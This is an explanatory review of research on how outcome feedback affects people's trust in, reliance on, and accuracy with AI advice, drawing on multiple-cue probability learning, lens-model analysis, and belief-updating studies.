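# Outcome feedback on AI correctness during assisted decision making

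## What outcome feedback is and how its effects are measured

Outcome feedback is information about the correct answer that a person receives after making a decision. When an AI has advised on the decision, it also shows whether the AI and the person were each right. A radiologist who calls a tumour benign despite an AI's warning gets outcome feedback when the biopsy results come back. A loan officer gets it when the borrower repays or defaults.

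In most AI-assisted decisions, the AI gives advice, such as an answer, prediction or recommendation, and the person makes the final decision. The person should follow good advice and overrule bad advice, but usually cannot tell which is which at the time. Seeing the outcomes of a series of decisions might teach people how much to rely on the AI, and perhaps in which cases. Whether it does depends a good deal on what researchers measure, because people's trust in the AI, their agreement with it and the accuracy of their decisions can change in different directions.

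### One trial, step by step

An experiment on outcome feedback consists of a series of short trials. Each trial begins with a case, such as a set of symptoms or a borrower's file. In many designs, the participant first records a judgment without help. The participant then sees the AI's advice, makes a final decision, and, in the feedback condition, sees the correct answer. Because the answer comes after the final decision, it can only affect decisions on later cases.

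*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) used speed dating as the task. Participants read about twelve couples and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then went through the same couples again, saw an AI's prediction for each, and revised their estimates. In half of the conditions, they next saw what the couple had actually done. The first two couples were practice, and the analysis used the other ten.

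Other designs arrange the steps differently. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) collected the first judgments in a separate session, so participants classified all the images alone and later classified them again with advice. Some experimenters skip the first judgment and show the case and advice together. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prefer this design because people often make no independent judgment before receiving AI advice in real decisions, and because a recorded first answer may anchor the second. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants learned the correct decision after each training case but not after the test cases that followed. This design measures how feedback affects later decisions, rather than decisions made while feedback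 continues.

### Who was right, and what the user can tell

On any single case the AI is right or wrong and so is the user, which makes four combinations. Suppose that an AI is right on 80 of 100 two-option cases, that a user working alone is right on 75, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The combinations then occur about this often:

| Combination | Cases in 100 | What the revealed answer can teach the user |
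|---|---|---|
| AI right, user right | 60 | Both can handle such cases; no hint about whom to believe in a dispute |
| AI right, user wrong | 20 | Following the AI would have paid |
| AI wrong, user right | 15 | Keeping to one's own judgment would have paid |
| AI wrong, user wrong | 5 | Agreement between the two is no guarantee |

The user and the AI agree on 65 of these cases. The results of those cases are evidence of how accurate each is in general, but only the 35 disagreements allow a direct comparison between the two.

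How much the user can work out also depends on whether the screen shows the AI's result, the user's own, or both. With two options, one verdict is enough if the user still remembers their first judgment. If the AI was wrong, the other option was correct, and the user can check the first judgment against it. With three or more options, a verdict of "right" still identifies the answer, but a verdict of "wrong" may not. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), participants had to tell apart the common cold, influenza and dengue fever. If a participant in such a task guesses dengue and the AI answers influenza, learning only that the AI was wrong leaves open whether the patient had dengue or a cold. Learning only that dengue was wrong leaves open whether the AI was right. Showing both verdicts makes clear who was right.

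The words "your answer" are also ambiguous, because they can refer to the first judgment or the final decision. If a user starts out right, switches to wrong advice and then reads "your answer was wrong", the feedback is about the final decision. The user has to remember the first judgment to see that it was right. If the design doesn't ask for a first judgment, the user may not have formed one, and a bad result after following the AI doesn't show how the user would have done alone.

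### Other information about the AI

Experiments may combine outcome feedback with several similar aids. One is a stated accuracy figure, such as "this system is correct in 80% of cases", which gives the user an average before any case has come up. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments in the field, that developers usually estimate such figures on test data and that accuracy in use can differ when the cases differ. Outcome feedback lets the user observe accuracy directly, though from a small sample. For example, an AI with a true accuracy of 80% will get six or fewer of ten cases right in about one run out of eight. Outcome feedback also shows the user which cases the AI got wrong, which an average cannot do.

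An explanation describes how the AI reached its prediction. Ahn and colleagues gave some participants bar charts of the variables that mattered most to the model, either across all couples or for the couple being judged. Such explanations arrive with the advice and can influence the current decision, but they do not contain the correct answer, and a wrong prediction can come with a plausible chart. Cognitive feedback, a term from older psychology, describes how the cues in a case relate to the outcome or to the person's own judgments, whereas outcome feedback gives only the outcome.

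### Measures of trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Peters and Scharlau had participants rate their trust in the advice and their distrust of it on separate scales from 1 to 7. Reliance is the behaviour of following the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence can also determine whether someone follows the advice.

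For tasks with a fixed set of answers, two rates describe how users respond to advice. Agreement when the AI is right is the share of cases with correct advice in which the user's final decision matches that advice. Agreement when the AI is wrong is the same share among cases with wrong advice, and many authors call it overreliance. Overall reliance is the same share across all cases. Discrimination is how well the user tells right advice from wrong, and it appears as a gap between the first two rates. Synergy is the final score minus the higher of the scores the user and the AI would get alone. If the user would score 75 alone and the AI 80, a final score of 78 means a synergy of minus 2, even though the user gained three points.

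Prices and probabilities need another measure, because people can move part of the way toward the AI's number. The usual choice is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first estimates a 40% chance of a second date, sees an AI prediction of 80% and settles on 60%, their weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means they kept their first estimate, and a value of 1 means they fully adopted the AI's prediction. The value is negative when people move away from the prediction and above 1 when they go past it, so a final estimate of 90% in the same example gives 1.25. The ratio becomes unstable when the first estimate and the advice are nearly equal, because the denominator approaches zero. Ahn and colleagues therefore excluded every case in which the two differed by less than 15 percentage points. They had planned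 a cut-off of 5 points, and they report that cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 points did not change the results qualitatively.

Ahn and colleagues call the weight of advice a measure of "behavioral trust", but it records reliance in the sense used here, whether or not the advice was correct. A person who scores 1 on every case has adopted all of the AI's estimates, including the wrong ones, and is exactly as accurate as the AI. Ahn and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately, as the distance between the final estimate and what the couple did.

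### A worked example

The table compares three patterns of behaviour to show why a higher score need not mean better discrimination. The AI is again right on 80 of 100 two-option cases. A user who rejects its advice chooses the other option, which is correct exactly when the advice is wrong. The synergy row assumes that the user alone would score no more than 80.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
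|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the AI is right | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement when the AI is wrong | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Overall agreement | 66% | 82% | 75% |
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 56 | 68 | 68 |
| Wrong advice refused (of 20) | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Final score | 66 | 74 | 81 |
| Synergy | −14 | −6 | +1 |
| d' | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The last row shows d' ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, which studies how people separate a signal from noise. It is the difference between the two agreement rates after each is converted to a position on the standard normal curve, so it equals 0 when a user follows right and wrong advice equally often. The positions are 0.52 and 0 for pattern A and 1.04 and 0.52 for pattern B, so d' is about 0.5 for both. The gap in percentage points shrinks from 20 to 15, which could be mistaken for a loss of discrimination, but rates bunch together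 as they approach 100%, and d' adjusts for that.

A user who moves from A to B becomes more compliant, accepting 12 more pieces of right advice and 4 more pieces of wrong advice, for a net gain of 8 cases. The score rises because the AI is usually right. A user who always followed the AI would score 80. Pattern C has the same agreement with right advice as B but refuses more than twice as much of the wrong advice, and it is the only one of the three that beats the AI alone. It does so by one case, because this user refuses 13 pieces of wrong advice and 12 of right advice.

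Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general point. If a user cannot tell right advice from wrong and agrees with a share A of all advice, the expected accuracy is

A × (AI accuracy) + (1 − A) × (1 − AI accuracy)

In a two-option task with an AI that is 80% accurate, a user who can't tell correct advice from incorrect advice has an expected accuracy of 20% plus 0.6 times A, where A is the rate at which the user agrees with the AI. Such a user can improve a great deal by agreeing more often, but on average can't beat the AI, and matches it only by agreeing every time. Even a user who judges the advice well will score below 80% if they agree on fewer than 60 cases in 100, because they will reject more correct advice than incorrect advice.

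Experiments produce the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI. When they were shown the AI's separate verdicts from photographs and from specifications, they agreed with right advice more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not improve.

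### Why a first judgment matters

Agreement rates can reflect a person's own skill at the task rather than their use of the AI's advice. The user from the earlier table is right on 75 cases alone and makes mistakes unrelated to those of the AI. If this person never looks at the advice, their final decisions will still match it on 60 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and on 5 of the 20 where it is wrong. Those rates, 75% and 25%, give a d' of about 1.35, close to pattern C, even though the person made no use of the AI.

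Recording a person's first judgment lets researchers separate the two. Von Felten and colleagues explain that one cannot infer reliance when the first judgment already matches the advice, since the person may have followed the AI or simply kept to the same view. They therefore count only cases where the first judgment and the advice differ, using two measures from earlier work. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice in which the person switches to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice in which the person refuses to switch. Both equal 1 for an ideal user. The person who ignores the AI switches in 0 of 20 cases and refuses to switch in 15 of 15, so their relative AI reliance is 0 and their relative self-reliance is 1, a pattern that was not visible in the agreement rates.

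This approach has become standard in research on whether reliance is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 collected a first judgment. Ten reported relative AI reliance, nine reported relative self-reliance, and 13 reported overreliance. Eight reported how often people switched, which, like overall agreement, does not account for whether the switch was a good idea. Counting only disagreements reduces the sample. In the example above, it excludes 65 of 100 cases and leaves only 15 for calculating the rate of refusing wrong advice.

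First judgments, which people make before they see the AI's advice on a case, are especially useful in research on feedback because revealed answers can teach people the task as well as the AI's reliability. A participant who gets better at diagnosing dengue will agree more often with a good AI, and less often with its errors, without relying on it any differently. Only first judgments can show that the participant's own skill has improved. However, von Felten and colleagues noticed during their study that repeated contact with an AI could affect first judgments too.

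### How rare such feedback is

Few experiments on AI advice give participants feedback on how their decisions turned out. Lai and colleagues reviewed 124 studies and found that 6 (5%) offered outcome feedback, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025). This count includes feedback on the user's correctness as well as on the model's. Most of what is known about reliance therefore comes from people who never found out, case by case, whether the AI had been right. Studies that give feedback also do not always isolate its effect. Berger and colleagues re-analysed 74 human–AI studies and found none that had experimentally compared giving feedback with withholding it.

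## What multiple-cue probability learning found about outcome feedback

Few experiments have given or withheld feedback about an AI, so much of the evidence on outcome feedback comes from older psychology. Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments on multiple-cue probability learning, in which people learn over many trials to predict an outcome from several imperfect cues. Like advice from an imperfect AI, an imperfect cue usually points to the right answer but sometimes doesn't. Participants typically saw the correct answer after every trial, but they often learned less from it than one might expect.

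### A typical experiment and its origins

*Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 references on the method and summarises most of them. In one early study (Todd and Hammond, 1965), 72 undergraduates tried to estimate a number on the back of each card. The cues were the size of a circle shown on the card, the position of a chord across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. In the standard version of the task, the participant makes an estimate, sees the correct number and goes on to the next card. Some cues matter more than others, and participants have to work out how much each one matters from the correct numbers. Even the best possible use of all the cues usually leaves some error.

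The method goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who argued that people perceive the world through uncertain cues. To judge an object's size, for example, they combine how far away it seems with how large it looks. Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens between the outcome and the person's judgment. Each cue's correlation with the outcome is called its validity, and its correlation with the person's judgments shows how much the person uses it. People judge well when these two sets of correlations match.

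Smedslund (1955) ran the first experiment on learning from several cues. According to Holzworth's summary, it showed that people could learn this way, but slowly and inefficiently, and that some learned much more than others. Hammond, Hursch and Todd (1964) then used regression to analyse clinical psychologists' judgments, and applied the same analysis to people learning an artificial task.

### The lens model equation

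The analysis fits two linear regressions to the same cues. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the person's judgments. Tucker (1964) showed how the two combine to determine the person's accuracy:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

The table defines each term and gives average values from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which pooled 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments.

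| Term | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| r_a, achievement | Correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes | 0.55 |
| G, matching | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions; 1 if the person weights the cues as the task does | 0.81 |
| R_e, predictability | How closely the best linear combination of cues tracks the outcome | 0.79 |
| R_s, consistency | How closely a linear combination of cues tracks the person's own judgments | 0.80 |
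| C, unmodelled agreement | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | 0.05 |

*The Impact of Evaluative Feedback on Learning and Performance* (Rose, 1974) sets out the derivation. Each regression splits its variable into a predicted part and a remainder, and the remainders are uncorrelated with the predicted parts. The correlation between judgment and outcome is therefore the sum of one term from the predicted parts and one from the remainders. If both variables have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of R_e and R_s and a correlation of G, which gives the first term. The remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²) and a correlation of C, which gives the second. C is above zero when people use the cues in a valid nonlinear way, or when they use information that the researchers left out of the regressions.

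Suppose that G is 1, C is 0 and R_e is 0.8, so the judge weights the cues correctly on average. If the judge applies those weights unevenly from case to case, with a consistency of 0.8, achievement is 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A perfectly consistent judge with the same knowledge achieves 0.8. A perfectly consistent judge whose weights are slightly wrong, with G at 0.8, achieves 0.64, the same as the inconsistent judge. Achievement alone therefore can't show whether someone lacks knowledge or applies it unevenly. Hammond and Summers (1972) called the two components knowledge and cognitive control, and argued that poor performance often comes from a lack of control.

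Data from real participants fit that argument. Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) gave 57 people a three-cue task with 200 trials. Participants achieved about 0.73, while the best linear rule would have achieved 0.83. Their consistency was about 0.90. Inconsistency alone would lower 0.83 to 0.75, so it explains most of the shortfall. Across the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, replacing each person with a regression model of that person's judgments would have raised average achievement from 0.55 to 0.64. The model uses the person's weights, including the mistaken ones, but applies them the same way every time.

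### Outcomes compared with information about the task

Todd and Hammond divided their 72 students into three groups. The first saw the correct number after each trial. The second received lens model feedback, which let them compare how much they relied on each cue with how valid the cue was. The third received both. Lens model feedback helped more than the correct numbers did, and students who received both did no better than those who received lens model feedback alone.

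Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) reported a stronger result, that outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and also made performance worse. They gave 30 undergraduates the outcome after every trial, information about the properties of the task, or both. The important comparison is between the two groups given task information, only one of which also saw outcomes. Later authors usually cite this study for the claim that outcome feedback can do harm, though its sample was small.

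Other experiments looked at which part of lens model feedback was useful. Newton (1965) had people predict students' grade averages from four cues and found that accuracy improved in the conditions that gave the cues' validities. Nystedt and Magnusson (1973) had 12 judges predict the achievement of 30 students from five test results. Knowing the tests' validities helped them substantially, but information about their own use of the tests added nothing. Karelaia and Hogarth report that a review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor (1989) similarly concluded that people learn more from information about the task than from information about their own judgments. Karelaia and Hogarth use the term "cognitive feedback" only for information about people's own judgments, while many other authors use it for both kinds.

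Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis also tested the effect of outcome feedback across studies. In the 163 environments where they could compare the first and last blocks of trials, achievement rose by 0.18, or 44% of its starting level, over an average of 103 trials. They related these gains to task features and the kinds of feedback available. Task information was associated with larger gains in the human part of achievement, G × R_s. They found no evidence that outcome feedback, or feedback about people's own judgments, improved performance. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments.

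This result is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would be, because the studies differed in their tasks and in how well participants did at the start, both of which affect how much room there is to improve. G × R_s rose by 0.35 on average where people received task information, but also by 0.28 where they received no feedback. Karelaia and Hogarth warn against reading much into such raw differences because the starting levels differed. The lack of a benefit across studies also doesn't show that outcome feedback is harmful.

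People do learn from outcomes in simple tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier work in which outcome feedback helped when there were only two cues. With three cues, Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) had 29 nurses make 200 predictions and see the outcome after each. The relative weights of the cues were two thirds, one third and zero for the first 100 trials, and then the weights of the first and last cues were swapped. Within the first 20 trials, the nurses relied most on the cue with the largest weight and least on the cue with zero weight. After the swap, they didn't get the order right again until the third block of 20 trials.

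### Why people abandon a good rule

The usual explanation for the poor results, which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen proposed in 1986, is that outcomes in an uncertain task are hard to interpret. Even the best available rule fails on some trials, and a failure does not show whether the rule was wrong or the miss was due to chance. Many people respond by changing the rule. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, point out that the rule they give up may have been the best one.

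A rule that is right 80% of the time has about a 97% chance of failing twice in a row at some point in 100 trials. Someone who drops any rule after two consecutive failures will almost certainly drop this one, even if they found it on the first trial. They may come back to it later, after trying something worse. In the lens model, R_s falls even if G, calculated over all the trials, stays high. A person who already knows the rule and sees no outcomes has less reason to change it, which would explain the results of Hammond, Summers and Deane.

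Several experiments support parts of this account. Peterson and Ulehla (1965) suspected that people sometimes choose less likely outcomes because they expect patterns in the sequence. They had 21 participants generate the events by throwing a die, which made a pattern implausible, and gave another 21 a prearranged sequence. Those who threw the die chose the most likely outcome more often. Earle (1973) asked some participants to reason slowly with pencil and paper and others to go by quick impressions. Those who reasoned slowly did better when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly (R_e = 1), but those who used quick impressions did better when there was a little uncertainty (R_e = 0.95). Bauer (1973) reviewed related experiments and suggested that people approach uncertain tasks by searching for rules that always work.

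Brehmer (1980) was pessimistic about learning from experience in general and, in Sieck and Arkes's summary, doubted that outcome feedback would lead to much improvement in probabilistic tasks. Outcome feedback may help even less outside the laboratory, where the recorded outcome can be wrong. Connolly and Miklausich (1973) added errors to the feedback in two simple judgment tasks and found that performance fell as the errors increased, mainly because participants became less consistent.

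There is also some evidence against the idea that seeing outcomes generally makes people erratic. Karelaia and Hogarth found that average consistency was higher in environments where people had a chance to learn (0.82) than in the others (0.77), and a difference remained after they controlled for how predictable the task was. The learning studies used several kinds of feedback, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcomes. But it does suggest that practice usually makes judgments more consistent, and that the harm found in 1973 may depend on people already having a good rule.

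### Castellan's periodic messages

Periodic summaries might help if single outcomes are hard to interpret. Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, tested this with 972 students in 32 groups. Each student saw 300 figures on a screen, one at a time. Each figure was a square or a triangle made of vertical or horizontal bars, and the student had three seconds to predict whether a left or right arrow would follow. The arrow then appeared for two seconds, so every student received outcome feedback on every trial.

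Most groups also saw a message every 10 or 20 trials. Depending on the group, it gave the student's percentage of correct predictions, the validity of each cue, the weight the student had been giving to each cue, or both validities and weights. The figures covered the most recent trials, all trials so far, or both. Only one cue was useful in task A, while both were useful in task B but one was better. The best strategy in either task was to follow the better cue every time. The table compares students' accuracy in the last 100 trials with the score from that strategy, calculated from the probabilities Castellan reports. Each range covers the three groups that received the same type of message.

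| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Always following the better cue | 82% | 80% |
| Outcomes only | 73.6% | 71.1% |
| Outcomes and percentage correct | 71.3–76.9% | 69.7–72.2% |
| Outcomes and cue validities | 73.4–75.1% | 67.4–70.1% |
| Outcomes and own cue weights | 72.8–75.6% | 69.9–71.0% |
| Outcomes, validities and own weights | 70.4–75.0% | 65.6–70.5% |

Accuracy did not differ systematically between the types of message. When Castellan looked at students' responses to each combination of cues, those who received weights or validities generally did somewhat worse than those who saw only outcomes, especially early on. Adding the percentage of correct answers did the least harm, but there was no sign that it encouraged students to follow the better cue every time.

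Castellan's study had no group without outcome feedback, so it can't show whether seeing outcomes helps or harms. In a task like this it must help at first, since nobody can guess whether triangles go with left arrows. Students who saw only outcomes were right on 60.9% of the first 100 trials in task A and 73.6% of the last 100. After 300 outcomes, they were still more than eight percentage points below the accuracy they could have reached by using a single cue.

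Information about the cues did not help Castellan's students, although it had helped Todd and Hammond's. Weston, Newell, Tunney and Shanks investigated this difference in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009). Added feedback usually helps when people estimate numbers from numerical cues, but it had failed to help, or had done harm, when cues and outcomes were categories. In three experiments, they found that it can help with categories too if it lets people work out a cue's polarity, meaning which value of the cue goes with which outcome. Castellan's messages gave a weight for "shape" without saying whether squares or triangles pointed left, so a student could read that shape had a weight of 0.60 and still not know what to predict for a triangle. Castellan's summaries may therefore have failed more because they lacked this information than because summaries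 in general don't help.

### A rule that is right 70% of the time

Participants in the cue experiments had to discover a good rule for themselves. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, gave people a rule, which makes their study much closer to AI-assisted decisions. As Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) describe the task in *Adapting to the algorithm*, participants looked at three grades on a student's report card and decided whether the student had made the honours roll. The rule was to answer "honours" if there were two or more A's and "not honours" otherwise, and it was right 70% of the time.

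Someone who always follows this rule scores 70%. Now suppose that a person follows it on a random 70% of cases and gives the opposite answer on the rest. By the formula of Schoeffer and colleagues for a user who can't tell right advice from wrong, the expected score is 58%:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The person loses 12 points by trying to catch the rule's mistakes without being able to recognise them. Psychologists call this probability matching, because the person chooses each answer about as often as it turns out to be right. Departing from the rule improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they do so. If they depart at random from a rule that is right 70% of the time, they are right in only 30% of those cases.

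Most participants in the honours study departed from the rule, and they scored lower than if they had followed it throughout. Participants who received outcome feedback departed from it more than those who did not. In one condition, Arkes and colleagues warned participants that most people can't do better than 70% and that those who try do much worse, but most still departed from the rule. Liang and colleagues suggest that participants may have done so because they doubted the rule, trusted their own knowledge of college grades, or took the warning as a challenge.

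A second task in the same paper suggests that people rely less on a rule when they trust their own knowledge. Participants picked baseball's Most Valuable Player from three candidates for each of 19 years. Arkes and colleagues told them that choosing the player whose team had finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball relied on the rule less and got fewer answers right, but felt more confident. Sieck and Arkes add that raising participants' motivation in the 1986 research reduced their use of the rule.

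Later experiments have not clearly reproduced the effect of feedback. Sieck and Arkes asked 114 students to play attorneys and predict whether survey respondents thought that terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their lives. Half of the students saw each respondent's answer during the first 120 cases, and then everyone judged 60 more without feedback. Some could click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which was right on 74% of the cases set aside for the experiment. On the final cases, students who had received feedback looked at the equation 30% of the time, and those who had not looked at it 43% of the time. The difference was in the same direction as in the earlier study but was not statistically significant. Both groups were right on 65% of the final cases, so both would have done better by copying the equation.

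In a much larger test, *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020) had 900 people with hiring experience choose between two applicants 20 times, with a formula available to predict job performance. Participants learned how far off their own predictions had been, how far off the formula's had been, both, or neither. Thiele, Jackson and colleagues expected all three kinds of feedback to increase use of the formula, with the largest effect when people could compare the two errors directly. None meaningfully changed how often people's choices matched the formula's or how close their predictions came to it. Twenty decisions may be too few to show an effect. In *Examining Factors Influencing Use of a Decision*, Jackson, Young and colleagues (2019) found that people relied more on an aid built on highly valid cues as they made more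 decisions.

These studies give little reason to expect outcome feedback to make people follow a good rule more closely. The evidence that it makes them follow the rule less closely comes mainly from one task, which used a simple rule that participants may have found easy to second-guess.

### Treating an aid's advice as a cue

The lens model can include an automated aid. The aid's prediction becomes another cue for the person, and the aid has its own lens model, since it combines cues to predict the same outcome. The chapter *Trust, automation and feedback* develops this extension and proposes giving users information about the aid's judgment policy and performance in advance.

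Seong and Bisantz tested such information, which they call meta-information, in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008). People who received it performed significantly better than those without it and could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also matched the aid's quality more closely. This agrees with the older finding that people learn more from information about how a task works than from outcomes alone.

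The lens model suggests one reason why it might help to know how an aid fails. Two aids with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may consistently apply the wrong weights, for instance by giving too much importance to a borrower's age, and a user who knows this can correct for it. Another may use the right weights but produce noisy predictions, which leaves the user nothing systematic to correct. The two aids look much the same in a list of right and wrong answers, at least until the list is long enough to reveal a pattern.

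Cues are most like AI advice when the user has little other information. In a two-option task where both answers are equally common and the AI makes mistakes equally often on each, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 between advice and outcome. The better cue in Castellan's tasks was about as good as such an AI, with a validity of 0.60 or 0.64. Castellan's students saw 300 outcomes and still did worse than they would have by following that cue. Users who see an AI's errors one by one are similarly tempted to look for exceptions that they cannot reliably find.

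In other ways, following an AI is easier. The advice is already an answer, so the user does not have to discover its polarity or combine it with other cues. The slow learning in cue experiments may therefore exaggerate how hard it is to learn that an AI is accurate. Inconsistency remains a problem, because participants in the honours study were inconsistent even though they knew what the rule recommended and how accurate it was. People may also judge an aid less evenly than a cue. Thiele and colleagues cite research by Dongen and Maanen (2013) in which participants excused their own errors as uncontrollable but attributed the aid's errors to lasting faults. The cue experiments also usually revealed the outcome within seconds, whereas a loan officer may wait years for it.

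The biggest difference is that users may know things the AI does not. Liang and colleagues gave participants an algorithm that was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard images. Participants working alone were right on about 95% of the easy images and 52% of the hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, someone who always follows the algorithm scores 70%, someone who always ignores it scores about 73.5%, and someone who follows it only on the hard images scores about 82.5%. Participants tended to ignore it on the easy images and rely on it on the hard ones. Always following the algorithm would have been a mistake in this study, unlike in the honours study, where most people were wrong to depart from the rule.

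To know when to depart from advice, a user has to learn when it is likely to be wrong, which is harder than learning how accurate it is on average. The value of the advice then depends on other features of the case, and a linear combination of cues does not capture that relationship. Rose's review of the early experiments reports that people learned nonlinear relationships more slowly than linear ones, and had particular difficulty when nobody had told them to expect nonlinear ones. People could still learn some nonlinear relationships. Edgell and Castellan (1973) found, in three experiments with 198 undergraduates, that people could learn from feedback to use a combination of two cues even when neither cue was informative by itself.

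## How one revealed result changes the next decision

A user has reason to lower their estimate of the AI's accuracy after learning that it was wrong on the last case, and to raise it after learning that it was right. How much the estimate should change depends on how much the user already knew. Researchers have compared the size of the change predicted by two simple models of learning with what people report and do.

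### Two models of updating

In Bayesian counting, the user keeps one count of the AI's successes and one of its failures. The counts can start above zero to represent what the user expected beforehand. Someone who expects a fairly good AI might start with four imagined successes and one imagined failure. The two counts define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible accuracy from 0 to 100% is. The average of the curve serves as the user's estimate:

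estimate = successes ÷ (successes + failures)

Suppose the counts stand at 8 successes and 2 failures, for an estimate of 0.80. One more failure would lower the estimate by 7.3 percentage points, to 0.727 (8 ÷ 11), while one more success would raise it by only 1.8 points, to 0.818 (9 ÷ 11).

In this case, the correct update is four times as large after a failure as after a success, because the failure is more surprising, so a user who reacts this way isn't necessarily biased against the AI. If the AI is right 80% of the time, there will be about four small rises for every large fall, and the estimate will stay at 0.80 on average. After a failure lowers the estimate to 0.727, it takes four successes to bring it back to 0.80.

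The other model is an error-correcting rule. After each result, the user moves a fixed fraction of the way from the old estimate toward the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of 0.80 falls to 0.72 after a failure and rises to 0.82 after a success. The fall is again four times as large as the rise, although the rule treats successes and failures alike. To show that people give an AI's failures more weight than its successes, researchers therefore have to compare the learning rates for each, because the raw changes will differ even without bias.

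Counting follows the same formula, but its learning rate shrinks as evidence builds up. The rate is 1/11 after ten cases and 1/101 after a hundred, so a failure that lowers the estimate by 7.3 points after ten cases lowers it by only 0.8 points after a hundred. With a fixed rate, recent results always weigh more than old ones. Counting makes better use of the evidence if the AI's accuracy is constant, but a fixed rate is safer if the developers may change the AI or the cases may become harder.

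### What ten results can show

Suppose a user knows that an AI is right either 70% or 90% of the time and thinks both equally likely. The table shows how much the user can learn from ten cases.

| Right answers in ten | Chance if accuracy is 70% | Chance if accuracy is 90% | Probability that this is the 90% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 34.9% | 93% |
| 9 | 12.1% | 38.7% | 76% |
| 8 | 23.3% | 19.4% | 45% |
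| 7 | 26.7% | 5.7% | 18% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 1.1% | 5% |

If an AI is equally likely to be right 70% or 90% of the time, seeing it get eight out of ten cases right gives almost no indication of which rate is true. The best strategy after ten cases is to guess 90% if it got nine or ten right and 70% otherwise, and that guess is wrong about 21% of the time. Reducing the error to 5% would take about 40 cases. Many experiments on AI advice show participants only ten or twenty results, so even someone who learned perfectly from them would often finish unsure how good the AI was.

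### How far people move their estimates

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compares people with the counting model. In the study, 240 participants each worked with a simulated AI on ten cases of grammar checking, ten of travel planning and ten of answering questions about images, for 7,200 trials in total. The AI was right on 30%, 60% and 90% of these cases respectively. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

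The model treats each person's initial opinion as if it came from a certain number of past cases, because someone with a firm opinion should change it less than someone with a vague one. To estimate that number, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. A person who would go from 80 to about 73 after one wrong answer is behaving as if they had already seen ten cases. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far (0.52 times) as they should have under the model, given each person's number.

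Participants also carried their estimates over from one task to the next. An estimate that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate about 3 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were using the same system, and poor results in one task could reasonably make them doubt it in another.

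In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) return to the same data and report that participants left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of trials. When participants did change it, they moved 0.95 times as far as the model required. The half-sized average therefore came largely from mixing trials with no change and trials with nearly a full change. The 0.95 figure may overstate learning because it excludes every trial without a visible adjustment. Participants who left their estimate unchanged may have learned nothing, rounded away a small change, or been tired of moving the slider.

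Participants changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy more often when the result was further from what they expected. Those who never changed an estimate in 30 trials saw results about as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates stayed 29.5 points from the AI's true accuracy on average, while the other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

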